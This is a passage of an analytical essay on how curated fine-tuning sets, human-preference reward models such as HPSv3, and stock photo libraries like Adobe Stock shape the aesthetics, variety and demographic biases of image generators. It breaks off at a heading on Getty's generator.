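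These margins are too large to dismiss as noise. Someone who asks for a picture of a corgi usually wants the picture to be attractive, and quality-tuning makes that much more likely without special wording in the prompt.

The raters' backgrounds could still have affected the outcome. Dai and colleagues do not describe the raters, and they caution that other annotators or guidelines might give different results. If the raters shared the selectors' taste, the test would partly measure how well the model had learned that taste. A nine-to-one preference probably also reflects agreement that blurry or badly lit pictures are worse.

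### Whether the model lost variety

Dai and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning made Emu's pictures more attractive without making the model less general. Three annotators per pair judged which picture matched the prompt better. They favored Emu over the base model by 36.7 to 21.0 percent on PartiPrompts and by 47.9 to 18.5 percent on Meta's prompts, with ties in the remaining cases. The researchers suspect that the handwritten captions helped. Emu also did well on prompts for sketches, cartoons and other stylized pictures. Raters preferred it to SDXL on 81.7 percent of these prompts in PartiPrompts and 75.5 percent in Meta's set. Both figures are higher than Emu's results on all prompts, even though the published guidelines are for photographs.

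This is good evidence that Emu can still draw the subjects and styles that people ask for, but it is little evidence about variety, because each comparison used one picture per model. For example, one prompt in the paper is for a woman in an apron working at a local bar. If Emu drew nearly the same woman in the same bar every time, the raters couldn't tell. In terms of the formula above, a model restricted to A can satisfy every prompt while producing a much smaller range of pictures.

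The paper does not measure how much pictures from the same prompt differ, or whose faces, homes and streets appear by default. The researchers also left out FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, because it agrees poorly with human judgment. That objection is fair, but FID would have given at least a crude signal of lost variety. They also give no separate results for prompts that request what the guidelines discourage, such as dull light or a cluttered room. *Position* (2025) presents evidence that aesthetically aligned generators override such requests.

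Raters could prefer the fine-tuned model's pictures even if fine-tuning had made them less varied. A person who sees one picture is no worse off if the model would have drawn a similar one for somebody else. The loss of variety would appear only across many pictures, and Meta's tests could not detect it.

### Fine-tuning sets since 2025

Most developers now use much larger sets. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed ten reports on leading image models from April 2025 to April 2026. All ten models were fine-tuned on chosen images before reinforcement learning. The researchers put the typical final selection at 100,000 to 1 million examples and conclude that this small share of the training data has a disproportionate effect on what users notice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta also used quality-tuning for conversations about images.

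Developers disclose less about these sets than Meta did about Emu's. The table covers *Z-Image* (2025) and two reports from Alibaba's Qwen team, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). It also covers *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the social media company Xiaohongshu, and Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026).

| Report | Size of the set | Desired qualities | Who or what chose |
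|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | Not stated | Clear, rich in detail, bright and photorealistic | Human annotators, no details |
| *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* | Not stated | High aesthetic quality | Filters and "manual curation", no details |
| *Z-Image* | Not stated | Consistent aesthetics and high fidelity | Filters, including a scorer trained on labels from "professional annotators" |
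| *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* | 50,000 collected and 50,000 synthetic | High resolution and fidelity | Human filtering, no details |
| *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* | Not stated | High quality and consistent style in chosen domains, such as posters and portraits | Not stated |

The first Qwen-Image report lists preferred image qualities, which readers can dispute. "Bright" and "photorealistic" would exclude most night scenes and all drawings if annotators applied the words strictly. The Qwen-Image-2.0 report has no such list. Fine-tuning took up only about 1 percent of that model's training steps, but each step used at least 4,000 examples. Counting repeats, the total was at least 40 million examples, compared with fewer than 1 million for Emu.

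Some companies disclose more about the people who judge images for testing than about those who choose them for training. The Qwen team recruited more than 200 evaluators from various professions to compare finished models. Baidu's engineers built a public test of aesthetic scorers because they wanted an alternative to tests that lean toward Western photographic traditions. Baidu names the art schools whose members rated the test's 1,000 images, including the Central Academy of Fine Arts in Beijing.

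Baidu also required its annotators to pass an aesthetic test before taking part. Its engineers found that people's aesthetic sensitivity varied widely and that training could not reliably improve it. Such a test keeps out careless raters, but it can also exclude careful ones whose taste differs from the test writer's.

Other developers let AI models do much of the image selection. One requirement for fine-tuning images in *SeFi-Image* was a minimum score for "captionability", meaning that a caption could describe the image's content objectively. This helps the model connect words with pictures, but it makes images whose appeal lies in their ambiguity less likely to be selected.

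One team's choices can also pass into another team's model. FireRed-Image-Edit, for example, builds on Qwen-Image. *Fine-T2I* presents an open dataset of about 6.1 million synthetic images, most of them from Z-Image. For each prompt, it generated up to three candidates and kept the one that an aesthetic predictor scored highest. *SeFi-Image* then used this dataset in a later stage of training. Its model may therefore have picked up some of the taste of Z-Image's annotators without its developers ever seeing the photographs those annotators rated.

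Companies usually keep their own sets private. *Fine-T2I* attributes the shortage of open alternatives to licenses that forbid redistribution and to prices that often exceed $10 per image. *Fine-T2I* also notes that taste has shifted within a few years from highly stylized pictures to natural, photographic ones. A fine-tuning set therefore also reflects the taste of the period when its images were chosen.

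### Attempts to protect variety

*Z-Image* describes fine-tuning as a way to narrow what the model produces, moving it from "a diversity-maximizing regime to a quality-maximizing operating point". Its developers try to limit the loss of variety with a program that estimates how rare each image's subject or style is and shows rare ones more often during training. FireRed's developers use a similar method. For *LongCat-Next* (2026), the developers grouped images by content and took the best example from near the center of each group, then added professional photography and digital art.

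Balancing helps a model remember rare subjects, but it does not ensure that pictures of the same subject will differ. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, makes the distinction precise. If each picture belongs to one concept, then

H(picture) = H(concept) + H(picture | concept).

The first term on the right measures the spread across concepts, which balancing increases. The second measures the average variety within a concept, such as how much pictures of weddings differ from one another. Users normally name the concept in the prompt, so they mostly see the variety within it. Choosing examples near the center of each group could even reduce that variety, because those pictures are the most typical.

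Z-Image's developers also use model merging. They fine-tune several versions with slightly different strengths, such as following instructions or making attractive pictures, and then take a weighted average of the models' internal parameters:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …

According to the developers, this evens out the biases of the individual versions. It would do little to correct a preference that all the versions share, for instance because the same scorer filtered all their data.

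Wu and colleagues state that deeper fine-tuning reduces variety and produces sharper but "more aesthetically conventional images". They support this with a theoretical argument and give no measurements. They argue that fine-tuning minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between a model and its target that lets the model ignore some kinds of picture. This appears to be a mistake. The usual training loss for image generators is more closely related to the forward divergence,

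D(data ‖ model) = Σ data(x) log [data(x) / model(x)].

This becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a picture in the data, so it penalizes the model for ignoring any part of the fine-tuning set, but not for ignoring pictures outside it. The survey's conclusion may still be right, but the more likely causes are a narrow selection and too many passes over it. If so, a more varied selection should help.

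Some indirect measurements are available in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*. Baidu's engineers list diversity scores for many models on a public benchmark called OneIG-Bench, where higher is more varied. In a separate test, their evaluators passed or failed each model's pictures on aesthetic design. Five models from other developers appear in both:

| Model | Diversity score | Passed on aesthetic design |
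|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.0 (Google) | 0.245 | 91.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.197 | 72.0% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 0.156 | 75.0% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.139 | 76.2% |

Evaluators rated images from Qwen-Image-2512 as better looking than those from the earlier Qwen-Image, but the newer version scored 23 percent lower on diversity. This is consistent with a trade-off between beauty and variety, though Google's model scored highest on both, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

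The table can't show how much fine-tuning contributed. Z-Image scores 0.194 for diversity, while its faster Turbo version scores 0.139. Developers made Turbo by training Z-Image to generate images in fewer steps and applying reinforcement learning, so this drop came after fine-tuning on chosen images had ended.

Hand-picked images don't always push a model toward conventional beauty either. *Pareto-Enhanced Portrait Generation* (2026) compares the image model FLUX.1 with a version that its developers had trained on manually selected images. This training brought the portraits closer to real photographs, improving FID from 35.17 to 28.20 (lower is better), but the score from ImageReward, a program that estimates human preferences, fell from 21.32 to 15.14 percent. The researchers, who were promoting a rival method, treat the fall as a loss of beauty. The people who selected the images may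 instead have preferred a look that ImageReward scores poorly.

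## Reward models that score images for general appeal

A reward model scores pictures based on people's choices between pictures. Developers can further train a generator to raise this score, instead of fine-tuning it on chosen pictures to copy. Widely used reward models include ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series. Developers also use them to filter datasets, pick the best of several generated pictures and rank rival generators.

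### From choices to a score

An annotator sees two pictures for the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each picture a reward r and assumes that only the gap between two rewards matters:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Developers fit the rewards to annotators' choices between pairs of pictures. If two pictures have equal rewards, people should choose each one half the time. If one picture's reward is higher by 1, people should choose it 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent of the time.

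### How the score shifts a generator

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes pictures, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring pictures more likely. A generator trained only to raise its score can end up making pictures that score well for bad reasons. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes training an early version of Stable Diffusion with several reward models. With HPSv2 as the reward, Stable Diffusion tended to add meaningless accessories and decorative spots of light that were not in the prompts.

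Developers therefore often penalize the generator for moving too far from its starting point. If they maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the ideal result for a given prompt is

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x) / β).

The constant β limits how far the model may move, and a smaller β allows a bigger shift. Real training only approximates this result.

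In an invented example, a generator is equally likely to answer a prompt in style A or style B, and the reward for A is higher by 1.

| β | A to B after training | Share in style A | Share in style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 2% |

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to annotators choosing style A over style B 73 percent of the time. At β = 1, the generator would therefore produce the two styles in the same proportions as the votes. At β = 0.25, it would almost never produce B, although annotators chose B more than a quarter of the time. This can happen even if no annotator disliked B.

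### How HPSv3 removes disagreement

Ma and colleagues documented how they chose both the images for HPSv3 and the people who judged them. Their dataset has 1.08 million images and 1.17 million compared pairs. Several steps in its construction reduce disagreement.

Before anyone compared pictures, the team collected about 5 million real photographs from the internet and kept 57,759 to represent the upper limit of quality. An aesthetic predictor selected them by taking the top 10 percent in each category. The team had retrained the predictor on 20,000 annotated images because they found that the open-source version had "a strong preference for oil painting".

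Annotators next had to pass a test drawn from 600 pairs that twenty professional artists had judged, with what Ma and colleagues call an 80 percent convergence rate. Each candidate saw 20 of these pairs at random and had to match the artists' answer on at least 16. Like Baidu's test for annotators, this one excludes some careful people as well as careless ones. Someone who guessed would pass about once in 170 attempts, but a candidate who shared the artists' preference on 70 percent of pairs would also pass less than a quarter of the time. If convergence means that a typical artist agreed with the group on 80 percent of pairs, more than a third of the artists would fail too.

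Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and the team trained HPSv3 only on pairs with at least 95 percent confidence. The confidence level can be higher than the share of annotators who agreed. In one example, 8 of 9 annotators chose the same picture, and the confidence was 98 percent.

A rule that keeps only image pairs with near-unanimous votes can make a divided group look unanimous. Suppose that 19 people compare pictures in styles A and B, that each person has a 73 percent chance of preferring A in any pair, and that a pair is kept only if at least 18 votes match. About 2 percent of pairs would be kept, and A would win practically all of them. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn that everybody prefers A.

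The confidence rule applied to 652,000 pairs, or 43 percent of the training data. The rest came from other sources:

- 250,000 pairs came from the dataset for HPSv2. A filtering model, which the team had trained on its own hand-curated examples, chose the pairs from which they drew this sample.
- 350,000 pairs from PickScore's dataset and 120,000 from ImageReward's were random samples, so they probably kept more of the original disagreement.
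- 150,000 pairs recorded which picture Midjourney users had selected.

The training method also discards the margin of victory in each pair, so a narrow win counts the same as a unanimous one. HPSv3 does estimate how uncertain each score is. Ma and colleagues added this estimate to cope with uncertainty or errors in the annotators' labels, and it raised accuracy on their own test from 76.3 to 76.9 percent.

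The annotators were also fairly young, with 88.95 percent aged 18 to 40. The paper presents this as an advantage because such a group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". But the age figure contradicts the paper's limitations section, which says that the team did not collect or use information about annotators' age, ethnicity or cultural background.

These steps produced a scorer that predicts its raters' choices well. When Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators, HPSv3's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.76 for an aesthetic predictor. Clean labels probably helped, since some disagreement comes from inattention. In one of the paper's examples, the quickest annotator answered in less than a second. But the correlation measures agreement only with this group's choices, not whose preferences the selection left out.

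### Requests for pictures that raters dislike

*Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives these reward models a harder test, with requests for blur, clashing colors, dull light and other qualities that raters usually mark down. It is a position paper that argues, with supporting experiments, that training for general appeal overrides what individual users want.

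The researchers took 300 captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four visual traits at random, such as brightness, emotion or realism. They then had Qwen3-VL, a large AI model, rewrite the caption to include descriptions of a bad rating on those traits, taken from an existing guide for annotators. Ten image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten version.

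The researchers scored both pictures against the original caption to measure how far the second departed from conventional quality. They also used a trait score from a smaller model, which rated the relevant traits without seeing the prompt. A large drop in score from the first picture to the second is a success here, because the rewritten prompts asked for qualities that lower the score.

| Generator | Further training | Change in HPSv3 score | Change in trait score |
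|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for the next two | −3.2 | −1.09 |
| DanceFlux | General appeal (HPSv2.1) and prompt match | −1.1 | −0.67 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | −2.8 | −1.03 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | −4.4 | −1.30 |
| SDXL | Starting point for Playground | −4.0 | −1.14 |
| Playground 2.5 | General appeal | −4.2 | −1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next two | −5.2 | −1.31 |
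| GenEval version | Following prompts | −4.9 | −1.26 |
| PickScore version | General appeal | −2.8 | −1.12 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | Not public | −9.4 | −3.26 |

DanceFlux did worst. In about 64 percent of cases, its picture from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture from the ordinary caption did. Because DanceFlux is Flux Dev with extra training, the difference between them is good evidence that this training made the generator less responsive. The PickScore version also changed less than the model it was trained from, though the difference is much smaller on the trait score than on HPSv3. Playground is an exception, since it changed slightly more than SDXL. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of SDXL's ordinary pictures, which left less room for quality to fall.

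The reward formula suggests how training can make a generator less likely to follow a prompt that it could already follow. In another invented example, a user asks for a gloomy picture, and the original model produces one 90 percent of the time and a cheerful one the other 10 percent. The gloomy picture earns 1 more point for matching the prompt, but the cheerful one earns 2 more for general appeal, so its total reward is 1 point higher. Training with β = 0.5 raises the share of cheerful pictures from 10 to 45 percent, and training with β = 0.25 raises it to 86 percent.

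Guo and colleagues then tested the scorers. They gave each one the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and checked whether it gave the higher score to the picture that matched the prompt better. They left out ties.

| Scorer | Kind | Picked the better match |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | Matches images with text | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | Matches images with text | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | General-purpose AI model | 85.3% |
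| PickScore | Reward model | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | Reward model | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 76.2% |
| MPS | Reward model | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Reward model | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Reward model | 38.1% |

HPSv3 gave the higher score to the wrong picture in 62 percent of cases, which is worse than chance. CLIP and BLIP, which several reward models are built on, did well, so the prompts were not too difficult for a small model. The results for PickScore and the first HPS also show that training on human choices does not always have such a strong effect.

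These percentages rely on Qwen3-VL to decide which picture matched. The same model had rewritten the captions, so its judgments may be biased toward its own interpretation of them. The researchers checked those judgments against 18 people, who each labeled 10 of 40 items. Excluding ties, the model agreed with them 92.3 percent of the time. The check was small and excluded images that might cause negative emotions, although emotion was one of the traits being tested.

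Errors by the judge are still unlikely to explain the result for HPSv3. Even if the judge was wrong in 7.7 percent of cases and HPSv3 was right in all of them, HPSv3's accuracy would rise only to 46 percent. But a gap of a few points between scorers may reflect the judge's errors, since GPT-5-Chat agreed with the judge about as often as PickScore did.

### Scores for real paintings

Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models on real works of art. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, an early Fauvist painting with unnatural colors, scored 1.73 on HPSv3, even with a prompt that asked for Fauvism. Nano Banana's pictures from the ordinary captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98. A larger test on about 10,000 paintings gave similar results. Some reward models scored the paintings below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini, whose pictures often contained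 obvious distortions.

The reward models had learned mainly from generated images and photographs, so low scores for paintings may partly reflect unfamiliar material. The researchers reply that the cause matters little if the scores discourage generators from producing such styles. That is a fair point about the consequences, but an unfamiliar medium could lower the score of a cheerful painting too, which weakens the claim that the scores show a bias against unsettling or unconventional art in particular. A separate test on emotions gives more direct evidence, with HPSv3 and DanceFlux showing the strongest bias against negative feelings.

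### Effects on the people in the pictures

Reward models can also change who appears in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor and two models that score how well a picture matches its prompt. They kept the generators' parameters fixed and gradually adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts to raise the picture's score. This shows which way a reward model pushes a picture, but not how much a fully retrained generator would change.

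One set of prompts named a person's race and gender and an ordinary activity, such as holding a cellphone. On average, optimizing for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexualized or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The amount of exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much in pictures of women as in pictures of men.

Another set mentioned only a job and a setting. The researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman from a prompt about a doctor, and then optimized the picture. Many of the people changed race:

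| Scorer | People first classified as Asian, Black or Latino who became White |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

The generator returning to its usual output could explain part of this shift, since the researchers had searched for unusual starting noise. To test this, they also ran the process in reverse, lowering the score. The people pictured then tended to keep their original race, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward, more non-Black people became Black. This suggests that the reward pushed the pictures in a particular direction. The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers assigned race by comparing the pictures' CLIP embeddings with those of portraits of people who had reported their own race.

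In the second part of the study, the models scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person. HPSv2 and ImageReward gave White people the highest average scores and Asian people the lowest, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest". Scores for jobs also tended to follow American employment figures, with women scoring higher in jobs done mostly by women, and men in jobs done mostly by men. The pictures sometimes also differed in earrings or background, but the pattern held across three datasets.

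HPSv3, which was trained partly on the HPSv2 dataset, was not among these scorers, but Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested it in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, which gave 16,000 pictures. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five reward models, including HPSv3, where the correlation was 0.52. HPSv3's scores also rose as faces became younger and fell as they became fatter.

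The same study found a similar tendency in people. Its 47 participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank higher the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was smaller when they judged quality than when they ranked by aesthetic preference. A developer can therefore reduce this bias by rewording the question, but probably can't remove it.

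Some developers now use general-purpose AI models as judges in place of annotators. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested 19 such models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on perceiving aesthetic qualities, assessing pictures and judging emotional responses. They measured how much each model's answers varied between demographic groups and how closely those answers matched people's preferences. Smaller models showed stronger stereotypes, and larger ones came closer to human preferences. Telling a model about the person whose taste it should predict often made the bias worse, especially for emotions. Adding a line about the user's age or gender is therefore not a reliable way to make a general score personal.

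### The case for a pleasing default

As with Emu, the main argument for general appeal is that most users want attractive pictures. When they don't specify the lighting, the generator has to choose it, and a scorer that predicts what most people like is a sensible guide. A scorer that gives a blurry or gloomy picture a low score is working as intended. Guo and colleagues concede that the reward models may be doing what their makers claimed, but they object to the goal itself.

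They also argue that a majority's preference does not justify overriding a minority's explicit request, and that an image editor would seem absurd if it blocked users from blurring a picture. Of the traits they tested, they consider only lack of clarity to be arguably a technical flaw, and photographers use even that on purpose. The argument is persuasive when users say what they want, but it gives little reason to change what a generator produces when they don't.

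It is also hard to argue that HPSv3 succeeded at its own task on the rewritten prompts. Ma and colleagues told annotators to consider how well a picture matched its prompt, so a score that doesn't reflect a clear request is partly wrong. The annotation guide may have contributed to this, because it told annotators to make a comprehensive judgment rather than consider only the match between text and image. That advice is reasonable for ordinary prompts, where an attractive picture seldom conflicts with the request.

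A generator can produce conventionally appealing images and still follow prompts for unconventional ones. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures scored well on HPSv3, and it departed furthest from conventional quality when prompted to.

### Whether disagreement is noise

Behind a single score for everyone is an assumption about why people disagree. In its simplest form, the rating that person i gives picture x is

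rating = q(x) + error,

where q(x) is the picture's true quality. If the errors are independent and average zero, they cancel out as more people vote, and the mean approaches q(x). Murray and colleagues reasoned in this way about the AVA photographs, whose votes mostly followed a bell curve, although they also recorded wider disagreement over unconventional pictures.

The alternative is to add a term for lasting personal taste:

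rating = q(x) + taste of person i for x + error.

Averaging removes both personal taste and error, but only the error is a mistake. Someone who likes dark, grainy photographs will still like them no matter how many other people vote.

*Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023) traces the first view to Immanuel Kant, who held that calling something beautiful means claiming that every rational person should agree. On this account, people disagree because personal interests such as desire interfere with their judgment. Feminist philosophers have objected that supposedly universal standards of taste tend to reflect the tastes of people who already had cultural authority. Goree and colleagues apply the same criticism to averaged image ratings, which they fear could make some differences in taste look legitimate and others look like errors.

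Goree and colleagues tested the idea by asking 165 people to compare pairs of photographs from AADB, an older dataset with average ratings for each picture. Participants chose the picture they enjoyed more, or neither. The ratings correctly predicted 43 percent of their answers, compared with about a third for random guessing. Accuracy for individual participants ranged from 29 to 58 percent, which the researchers take as evidence that the ratings represent some people's taste much better than others'.

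The range is weaker evidence of differences between people than it appears, because each person's figure comes from only 80 pairs. Even if the ratings matched the preferences of all 165 people equally well, chance alone would produce a range of roughly 28 to 57 percent. The low average is more informative, although some of the gap may come from the wording, since the original raters judged "aesthetic" quality rather than enjoyment.

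Other results from the study support the idea of lasting taste. One participant wrote, "I always pick the dogs", which is a consistent preference rather than a random error. The old ratings predicted people's choices better for some subjects, such as brown bears, than for others, such as rifles and military uniforms. People also agreed strongly about some pairs, so the average captures something many of them share.

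Age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict who would disagree with the old ratings. Together with the content and style of the pictures, they explained only 2.3 percent of the disagreement. Most participants came from mailing lists at one American university, so the result is weak evidence about differences between countries. It does suggest that to represent the full range of taste, the HPSv3 team would have to stop discarding pairs on which people disagree, as well as recruit older annotators.

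Personalization is not an easy solution either. Goree and colleagues adjusted a scoring model to each participant using 20 of that person's choices. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the spread in accuracy between participants doubled, so the adjustment helped some people and hurt others.

Average taste also changes over time. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. This is plausible because many critics of the time hated the picture. Most paintings that critics disliked were not later recognized as masterpieces, so a low score is not a sign of merit. But a generator trained to avoid low scores would produce fewer images that later viewers might admire, along with fewer bad ones.

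## Stock photographs and footage as training data

Photographers make stock photographs in advance, and agencies license them to many customers for advertisements, websites and brochures. Agencies were selecting pictures for general appeal, measured by sales, long before anyone trained a reward model. Some developers now train image and video generators largely on these collections. They do this mainly for legal reasons, since an agency can license millions of pictures at once, but the models also learn from whatever the agency's rules allow.

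A stock library can work as a very large exemplar set, since every picture in it met somebody's standard for a usable commercial image. Those standards had a wide reach even before generative AI. In *The image factory*, Frosh (2003) put the stock industry's share of the images that define consumer cultures at about 70 percent.

### How an agency chooses pictures

Adobe Stock, the library most closely linked to Adobe's Firefly generator, asks contributors for photographs that are in focus, well lit and free of obvious grain. Adobe warns that some work "may look great in an art gallery but isn't ideal for stock", and suggests that contributors ask themselves whether a customer would buy the photograph. Moderators can reject a photograph for its lighting even when the exposure is true to the scene. Adobe also advises contributors to consider leaving room for a designer to add text, which favors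 blank walls and open skies.

The rules on focus and light resemble those in Meta's guidelines for Emu, but Meta's annotators also looked for vibrant colors and a compelling story. According to Adobe's *Photo editing best practices*, stock customers prefer "clean, versatile photos with natural color". A photograph that tells a particular story usually suits fewer buyers than a versatile one.

Photographers have had an incentive to take generic pictures for about a century. Eye (1994), a design magazine, describes how photographers in Weimar Germany often worked without a commission. This discouraged political pictures, because a photographer could sell a generic one to either a liberal or a conservative publication. Mayes, writing as an insider in *Stock Photography*, describes how modern agencies study advertisements and demographic research for signs of demand, then make pictures based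 on what they learn. Mayes calls the result a distortion of the culture it reflects, "or more politely, an interpretation".

Legal rules narrow the selection further. Anyone recognizable in a photograph must sign a model release, which permits commercial use. Adobe's *Common reasons for content refusal*, updated in June 2026, also lists logos, identifiable packaging, street art, and pictures that mainly show a distinctive toy, garment or piece of furniture. Moderators may refuse pictures that imply a newsworthy event. The rules protect buyers from lawsuits, but they make it hard to sell a photograph of an ordinary shopping street, which is full of brand names and strangers. Such a library probably has many pictures of tidy, unbranded rooms and few of protests, though this is inferred from the rules and not from a count.

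Contributors also write their titles and keywords for buyers. Adobe tells them to think about how a buyer might search, and Shutterstock, another large agency, says this text connects a customer's needs to the product. If a developer uses the agency's keywords as captions, the model learns what "success" or "family" looks like from pictures that people hoped to sell under those words. Writing new captions, as Meta did for Emu, reduces this effect.

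### Who appears in stock libraries

Singh, Chayko and colleagues (2019), in *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?*, compared the people in online pictures of four occupations with American employment figures. They used the search engine Bing to collect up to 100 photographic portraits per occupation from each of several websites, in the summer of 2018 and again in 2019. Software then labeled the most central person in each picture as a man or a woman. These are the average shares of women:

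| Occupation | US workforce | Shutterstock | Bing, all websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 89.3% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Librarian | 79.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Computer programmer | 21.2% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Civil engineer | 14.6% | 27.0% | 14.5% |

Shutterstock's pictures included almost no male nurses, which exaggerated a stereotype, but women made up a far larger share of their programmers and engineers than of those in the workforce. With about 100 pictures per occupation, the gap for librarians could easily be due to chance. Results from the web as a whole were closer to the workforce for every occupation except programmers. Singh and colleagues credit human editors with challenging stereotypes, which fits the results for engineers but not for nurses. Bing's ranking may also have affected which pictures they found.

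Dinour and Shefchik (2024), in *Representation Matters*, studied Adobe Stock itself, nine months before Adobe released Firefly. They searched for photographs of breastfeeding and took the 2,284 that the site ranked as most relevant, or 2 percent of the results. Students coded the pictures, which left 2,231 for analysis after the researchers removed unsuitable ones and made a few other adjustments. The results describe a very uniform scene:

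- On a scale of 11 skin tones, 96 percent of the parents whose skin the students could rate fell in the light group and 1 percent in the dark group.
- Some 58 percent of the pictures had a studio or nondescript background, and 30 percent showed a home. Restaurants appeared in 0.5 percent.
- Where the parent's face was visible, 60 percent were smiling. Only 3 percent looked tired, grimaced or frowned.
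- Sixteen pictures showed any assistive equipment. In 13 it was a pair of glasses and in three a wrist brace, so nobody had a wheelchair, a cane or a hearing aid.

The students, all white women, agreed exactly on a parent's skin tone only 60 percent of the time, but almost all their disagreements were among the three lightest tones, so they hardly affect the main result. The correct proportions are hard to name because Adobe Stock serves an international market. But 1 percent is very low for an activity this common. In the United States, 74 percent of non-Hispanic Black infants born in 2019 were breastfed at some point.

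The sample shows what a buyer would find first, and the other 98 percent of the results may be more varied. A developer who trained on the whole library would include those pictures too, but one who kept only the pictures that sell or rank well might get a set closer to the sample. Both studies also cover narrow subjects, and neither compares the ages of the adults or the regions they come from.

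### What Adobe trained Firefly on

Adobe released Firefly in March 2023 as a "commercially safe" alternative to generators trained on pictures scraped from the web. According to Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (2024), the company said it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, a database of hundreds of millions of licensed images.

Adobe gives two reasons for this choice, fairness and legal safety. It states that training on web content without permission is unfair to creators, and that it pays Adobe Stock contributors for the use of their work. Customers on qualifying plans can also get indemnification, a promise to cover certain intellectual property claims over generated images. Both are advantages over scraping, but Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images* reports that some artists felt coerced into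 giving permission.

In April 2024, Bloomberg revealed that the licensed images Adobe used to train Firefly included some made with Midjourney and other rival generators, which contributors had uploaded to Adobe Stock. Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that these contributors also received Adobe's bonus payments for training data. Adobe put the share of AI images at 5 percent, which would be 5 million images if the training set held 100 million. The company told Bloomberg that every submission goes through moderation.

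Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor of copyright and advertising law, thought that training Firefly on Midjourney images probably made it no less commercially safe. But in a passage quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), she said it undermined the idea that Firefly was unique. It also undermines the idea that Firefly's taste is unique, since the model could pick up some of the look of scraped data from those images without Adobe scraping anything.

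Later disclosures show that Firefly was trained on more than Adobe Stock. In a summary required by European law, Adobe (2025) reported using more than 1 billion images and at least 10,000 hours of video to train Firefly Image Model 5. The sources included commercially licensed collections, other private datasets, Open Images (a public dataset under permissive licenses), public domain pictures from sites such as Flickr, and synthetic images from Adobe's own models. The models listed include Firefly Image Model 5 itself, presumably an earlier version.

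The summary doesn't name Adobe Stock or show how much each source contributed. In July 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) gave the summary's account of private data sources a transparency score of about 17 out of 100, compared with 81 for public sources. The summary's section on synthetic data covers only images that Adobe made or ordered. Adobe Stock still accepts AI-generated pictures from contributors who label them, but these would count as licensed data, so readers can't tell whether Adobe still trains on them.

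By August 2026, Adobe was also paying for new material. Adobe (2026) lists stock footage, purchased datasets, scenes newly filmed with production teams around the world, and synthetic data, some of it from Firefly Image Model 5, as training data for Firefly Video Model 2.

The Firefly app also offers models from other companies, including Runway and Google, and Adobe's promises about training data don't apply to them, according to Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'*.

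### Getty's generator and stock footage

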